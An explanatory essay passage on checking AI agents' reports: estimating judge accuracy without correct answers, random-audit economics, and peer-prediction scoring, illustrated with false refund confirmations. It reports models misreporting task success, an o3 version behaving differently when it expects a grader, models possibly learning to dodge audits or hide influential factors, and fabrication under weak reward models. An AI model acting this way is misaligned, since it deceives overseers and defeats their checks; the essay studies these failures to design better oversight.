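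If nobody can check even a sample, an evaluator might try to estimate several judges' accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose three judges are equally accurate, make their mistakes independently and are as good at recognising true outputs as false ones. If each is right 90% of the time, any two will both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of outputs. An evaluator who sees 82% agreement can infer 90% accuracy, but only by also assuming that the judges do better than chance, because 10% accuracy would produce the same agreement.

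Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general version in 1979. Doctors could use it when several of them had assessed the same patients and nobody knew the right answers. The method starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each judge's error rates against that guess. It then revises the guess by giving more weight to the judges who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. With three judges giving yes-or-no verdicts, there are seven unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge, and the overall error rate of the outputs. The eight possible patterns of verdicts supply seven independent frequencies, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns.

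Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough to estimate error rates if the evaluator applies both to two groups with different rates of disease. There are six unknowns, and each group supplies three independent frequencies. Each test must have the same error rates in both groups.

Both methods normally assume that the judges' mistakes are independent once the truth is fixed. If the judges were three copies of one model that always gave the same verdict, an evaluator who estimated their error rates from their agreement would conclude that they were never wrong.

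Shared mistakes can also distort the method's results when the judges often disagree. Suppose 70 of 1,000 refund messages are false. The transcript contains a sign of the failure in 14 of these cases. In the other 56, the bank rejected the payment after the log ended, so the transcript looks just like that of a real refund. Three judges read the transcripts, and each independently flags 90% of the 14 and 2% of the other 986.

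The 56 hidden failures produce the same pattern of verdicts as the true messages, so the Dawid–Skene method would group them together. Given enough messages like these, it would estimate an error rate of 1.4% and a sensitivity of 90% for each judge, when the real figures are 7% and about 20%. The model would fit the verdicts perfectly, so the mistake could not be detected from them, and adding more judges who read the same transcripts would only make the wrong estimates more precise. The Hui–Walter method would fail in the same way.

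Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that found different language models often make highly correlated errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that reliability statistics computed without correct answers describe the outputs and the checklist more than the judge. Measuring how often the judge is right requires correct answers for at least some outputs.

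De Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes testing a judge without any correct answers. The judge produces an example similar to the one it has labelled, then answers one of two challenges, chosen at random, about whether the examples match on a list of criteria. A bluffing judge has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so at most one in 64 of passing three. But someone has to supply the criteria, and de Wynter acknowledges that if the true criteria are unknown, the guarantee holds only relative to the ones supplied. A judge could therefore prove that it can look for a confirmation number without being able to tell whether the bank paid.

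In the refund example, a modest audit would show that the judges' estimate of 1.4% is too low. If clerks checked 300 random messages against the bank's records, they would expect to find about four false ones if that estimate were right, and about 21 at the true rate of 7%.

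## What keeps reports honest when few or none are checked?

Random audits measure how often reports are false and can also deter false ones. If claimants don't know which claims an agency will check, anyone who files a false claim risks being caught, even if the agency checks only a few. Economists have worked out how few checks are needed to make honesty the better choice for claimants, and when that result doesn't hold.

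### Paying to see the record

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed a contract between two parties, one of whom has an uncertain income that the other can't see. Verification costs money but reveals the income without error. For example, an investor might put money into a small firm whose earnings only the owner knows. If the investor's share depended only on the owner's report, the owner would always report the figure that led to the smallest payment.

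If the contract fixes in advance which reports the investor will check, the best arrangement looks like ordinary debt. The owner pays a set amount, and the investor inspects the accounts only if the owner reports that the firm earned too little to pay it. If the report is true, the owner pays less.

Townsend also showed that checking every such declaration can be wasteful. Suppose the firm earns either $100,000 or $40,000, and the owner owes the investor $60,000 in a good year and $30,000 in a bad one. After a good year, an honest owner keeps $40,000. An owner who claims a bad year keeps $70,000 if the investor doesn't check and, under the contract, loses everything if the investor does. If the investor checks a share p of bad-year claims, a lying owner keeps $70,000 × (1 − p) on average. That falls below $40,000 once p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, so the investor can skip more than half the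 checks. Even fewer checks would deter an owner who dislikes risk, like the one in Townsend's model.

Later economists focused on random audits. Kim Border and Joel Sobel (1987) studied an authority trying to collect as much as it can from people whose wealth it can't see. Under the best schemes, people who report more wealth pay more but face fewer audits, since nobody gains by pretending to be richer. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) found that, under a wide range of conditions, it is best to audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true. The reward deters lying without a harsher punishment, because a liar gives up the chance of receiving it.

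### The deterrence condition

Suppose a false report gains V if the evaluator accepts it and costs L if the evaluator catches it, which happens with probability d. An honest report gains nothing. The average payoff from lying is (1 − d)V − dL, so lying doesn't pay when:

d ≥ V ÷ (V + L)

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which applies this condition to language-model agents, also accounts for the effort of preparing each kind of report. If a convincing lie takes more effort than the truth, a lower d is enough.

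The probability d is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit exposes the lie. If audits expose only half of the lies they examine, the evaluator has to carry out twice as many to keep d the same. If the auditors read a transcript that looks the same whether or not the refund went through, they will penalise honest and false reports equally often, so no audit rate will favour honesty.

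In the earlier refund example, a rater who couldn't see the payment scored a false claim at 8 and an honest admission of failure at −5. Suppose the developer audits a share p of the claims during training and gives each false claim it catches its true value of −10. A false claim then averages 8 − 18p, so admitting the failure scores better only if p exceeds 13/18, or about 72%. If the developer instead scored each false claim it caught at −122, auditing just over 10% of claims would be enough to make admitting the failure score better.

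### Two kinds of claimant

The condition doesn't determine what claimants do when they would gain equally from lying and honesty. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) assume that such claimants choose whatever harms the agency most.

In one example, half of the claimants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. The agency audits a share p of claims for the higher payment, and the penalty for a false claim is 4. Someone who qualifies for the lower payment gets 1 by being honest and 2 − 4p on average by lying, so lying pays more only if p is below 1/4.

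At an audit rate of exactly 1/4, being honest and claiming the higher payment both pay 1. The agency's net benefit per claimant, after payments and audit costs, is 1.875 if everyone is honest but only 0.25 if everyone claims the higher payment. Raising the audit rate to 26% makes honesty strictly better and costs the agency only 0.005 more per claimant. No rate above 1/4 is optimal, because the agency can always save a little more by moving closer to 1/4.

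Das and colleagues extend this to any number of payment levels. If the agency fixes its audit rates in advance, everyone who qualifies for less than some level lies, and everyone else is honest. They give a fast algorithm that finds rates as close to the best as the agency wants. Even under the best rates, some people may still lie. For instance, if nearly everyone qualifies for the top payment, audits can cost more than the agency would lose to the few lies they would prevent.

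An agency could also wait to see how many people claim each payment before setting its audit rates. Das and colleagues prove that waiting can't guarantee a better result than fixed rates, assuming that no single claimant can noticeably change the totals and that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments.

A limited audit budget creates a different problem, because more false claims lower the chance that any one of them is audited. In the two-payment example, say there are 1,000 claimants and the agency can afford 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher payment and the agency can audit 40% of them. Lying is then worth 0.4, so people stay honest. If all 1,000 claim the higher payment, the agency can audit 20% of them. Lying is then worth 1.2, so people keep lying.

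By their formula, the agency can rule out the second outcome in this example with a budget of more than 250 audits, but no audit policy can do so with 250 or fewer. Once everyone is reporting honestly, just over 125 audits would be enough to keep them honest, so the agency needs about twice the capacity it would normally have to use.

The model assumes that audits are never wrong, and under that assumption larger penalties can only help the agency. Michigan's MiDAS system shows the danger of that assumption, because the state agency imposed severe penalties on people it had wrongly accused of fraud.

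### When honesty makes audits look wasteful

The agency in this example commits to its audit rate. An auditor who instead decides case by case whether an audit is worthwhile will have less reason to audit as reports become more honest. Economists call this an inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two AI models, a solver that does the work and an auditor that decides whether to challenge it.

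Suppose an auditor gains 10 from catching a false claim and loses 1 for each audit. The auditor breaks even when 10% of claims are false. If fewer are false, the auditor does better by not auditing, so the solver can lie safely. If more are false, the auditor checks every claim and the solver stops lying. In the only equilibrium, 10% of claims are false and the auditor checks just often enough that the solver does equally well by lying or telling the truth. If the solver gains 1 by lying and loses 4 in reward when caught, that audit rate is 1/4.

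Doubling the penalty for getting caught to 8 cuts the audit rate to 1/8 but leaves 10% of claims false. The resources an audit takes and the auditor's reward for catching a false claim determine that share, so it falls if audits take fewer resources or the reward rises. Halving the resources per audit would lower it to 5%. Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training because models may not settle at this balance point.

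An auditor who commits to checking 26% of claims can do better than this, but once everyone is honest, the audits find nothing. A manager looking for savings might see little reason to keep a team that hasn't caught anyone in a year. Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits* that a costly audit may no longer be in the principal's interest by the time it is due. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether the principal has kept a promise to audit at random.

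One remedy is to let someone else decide what to audit. *Delegation as Commitment* (Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government that puts a manager in charge of tax audits, and pays the manager according to publicly visible totals, can do as well as one that could bind itself completely. A company could similarly give its audit budget to a separate team that isn't judged by how many errors it finds. It could also publish a fingerprint of its random selection list in advance, so that outsiders could later confirm it checked the cases it drew.

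### What a penalty can do to an AI system

Penalties can change a language model's behavior through training, although a fine does not deter the model as it would a taxpayer. A low score after a false claim makes similar claims less likely, whether or not the model understands why. After training ends, an audit changes the model only if the developer uses the result to retrain it.

Training may also teach the model to recognise audits rather than to be honest. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested changed its behaviour according to what it believed its grader wanted. A model like that might tell the truth only when a check looked likely, so audited cases should look the same as the rest.

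Penalties can also apply to the company that deploys the system. Suppose a company's agent sends 700 false refund messages a month out of 10,000, and adding a state check to prevent them would cost $7,000 a month. If a regulator audits a random 2% of the messages and fines the company $1,000 for each false one, it can expect to pay about $14,000 a month in fines, so the state check is worth buying. If the regulator audits only 0.5%, the expected fines fall to $3,500 and the company saves money by leaving the agent as it is.

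Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Even in the refund example, an agent could send thousands of false messages before the first audit result came back.

No penalty can deter a mistake that the model didn't detect, such as reporting a refund as paid when the bank rejects it after the log ends. But the model can learn to word all its refund reports more carefully. With a large enough penalty, the true statement "the payment service accepted the refund" would score better than "the refund has been paid".

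Penalties don't have to involve money. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who repeatedly gives a resource to one of several participants, based on how much each claims to need it. The planner can audit the winner afterwards but can't impose a fine or take the resource back, so the only punishment is worse treatment in later rounds. Even so, the paper's method needs very few audits. The proven upper bound on their number grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it is only about twice as high for a million rounds as for a thousand.

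A company could use the same approach with the firms that supply its agents by sending less work to any supplier it catches making false claims. The result depends on participants planning ahead and caring about future rounds, which is more plausible for a supplier than for a model.

### Experiments with audits

Very few experiments have tested how audit rates affect what models report. In the most direct one, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model using scores from a weak reward model that couldn't check facts. They audited a random share of outputs, replacing the weak model's score with one from two stronger reward models and subtracting a fine if the weak model's score had been far too high.

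The researchers varied the audit rate and the fine but kept their product constant. In the simplest economic model, all such combinations should deter equally well. They then measured how often judges preferred the trained model's answers to its answers from before training.

| Audit rate | Relative size of fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
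| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with mild penalties worked better than rare audits with severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to training, where a few very large penalties can dominate an update and make the signal erratic. Auditing 10% of refund claims and scoring each exposed lie at −122 may therefore work less well than a higher audit rate with a smaller penalty, even though the two are equivalent under the deterrence condition.

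Auditing only the outputs on which two weak reward models strongly disagreed was about as effective per audit as auditing outputs at random. The share of outputs audited was meant to be 5% but rose to 8.2% as the model changed, which made the amount of auditing harder to control. Slightly more outputs than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit, possibly because the model was learning to avoid audits, though this could be chance.

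This experiment measured the general quality of the answers, so it doesn't show whether audits made the model more honest. That matters because the weak reward model encouraged fabrication. Without audits, the trained Qwen models invented details in 97% of tests about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things.

The choice of which reports to audit can encourage dishonesty. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question and then rate how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. A checker can test a rating by changing that part a few times and seeing how often the answer changes. This gives only a noisy estimate of the part's influence, so even an honest rating usually loses some points when tested.

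If the checker concentrates on the parts of the input that the model rates as important, the model can avoid losing points by rating everything as unimportant. Under this rule, a simulated agent that always chose the highest-scoring report hid 36.9% of the influential parts. When the audits didn't depend on the report, it was always honest. Reserving 10% of the audit budget for checks that ignored the report made about 98% of its ratings honest. The share a company needs will vary. Under the same scoring formula, if altering any part of the input changed the answer half the time and the checker made three changes to each part, the reserved share would have to exceed 25% for an honest report to score higher than one that hid everything.

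Zhang and colleagues then gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a choice of reports. When a table showed each report's expected score, the models nearly always hid the influential parts under the first rule and told the truth under the second. They adapted much less when they had to work out the best choice themselves from a description of the rule.

The same weakness could affect refund reports. If a company checks only the messages in which its agent expresses doubt, and marks the agent down for some of them, training may teach the agent to stop expressing doubt. Checking a few confident messages at random would reduce that incentive.

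Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver and an auditor together on programming problems. The solver could write code or decline, and the auditor could write a test intended to expose a bug. The share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6% when the rewards changed during training, but stayed near 60% when they were fixed. On a separate benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards also submitted less wrong code, partly because it declined more often, and it solved fewer problems than a version trained with a simple fixed reward. The researchers did only one training run of each kind. They could run the code to find out whether it worked, so they always had the deciding record.

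None of these experiments shows how often a developer would have to check an agent's claims against outside records to keep them honest.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Peer prediction is designed to reward honesty without checking any reports against the truth. The evaluator asks two or more people or models about the same thing and rewards each one according to how well its report helps to predict the others'.

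Rewarding models for agreeing with each other can fail to keep reports honest when one answer is much more common. Suppose 70 of 1,000 messages confirming a refund are false, and two models each have separate evidence that points to the right answer 80% of the time. The first model's evidence will point to a failed refund for 242 messages, of which 56 are real failures and 186 are false alarms. The second model's evidence will agree on only 82 of those 242, or 34%. A model rewarded for matching the other should therefore report "paid" even when its own evidence points to a failure.

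A better rule pays for information. A third model, the predictor, estimates what the second model will report, both before and after it sees the first model's report:

score = log₂(probability of the second report after seeing the first ÷ its probability before)

If both models are honest, the second reports failure for 24.2% of all messages, 33.9% of those for which the first reports failure, and 21.1% of those for which the first reports "paid". These rates give the following scores.

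| First model reports | Second reports failure | Second reports "paid" |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | +0.49 | −0.20 |
| "Paid" | −0.20 | +0.06 |

When its evidence suggests that the refund failed, the first model now averages about +0.03 for reporting failure and −0.03 for reporting "paid". When its evidence suggests that the refund went through, it averages just above zero for reporting "paid" and −0.05 for reporting failure. Honest reporting averages higher in both cases, as long as the other model is honest too.

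But the models could also settle on reports that contain no information. If both always report "paid", the predictor already gives the second report a probability of 1 before it receives the first, so every score is log₂ 1, or zero. Neither model can raise its score by changing only its own reports. Honest reporting scores higher, averaging about 0.01 per message, but training could still get stuck on these uninformative reports.

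A more serious problem arises when both models rely on the same irrelevant clue. Suppose half of the messages contain a confirmation number, and both models report "paid" when they see one and failure otherwise. Once the predictor has learned this pattern, the first report raises its probability for the second from 50% to 100%, which gives a score of 1 every time. The models would score nearly 100 times as much as they would for honest reports, even if the number had nothing to do with whether the bank paid.

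*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses this scoring rule to evaluate and train language models. It builds on an earlier proof that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives participants higher scores, provided they all start with the same expectations about the answers. The paper also proves an approximate version for participants with different expectations, if there are enough of them and they are drawn from the same population. Both proofs assume that each participant has one private answer and can either report it or distort it, so they don't cover shared clues like the confirmation number.

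In their experiments, the predictor could be much weaker than the models it scored. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made less truthful and retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even with a predictor of 135 million parameters. Language models used as ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models differed in size by more than a hundredfold.

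These results are encouraging for questions where each model knows something about the answer, such as those from 85 subject areas that Qiu and colleagues used. Refunds that fail after the log ends are different, because models that read the same transcript will all tend to report "paid", and their reports will predict each other well. To discourage models from relying on a shared clue, the company could check some of their reports against the bank's records and give those checks more weight than agreement between models.
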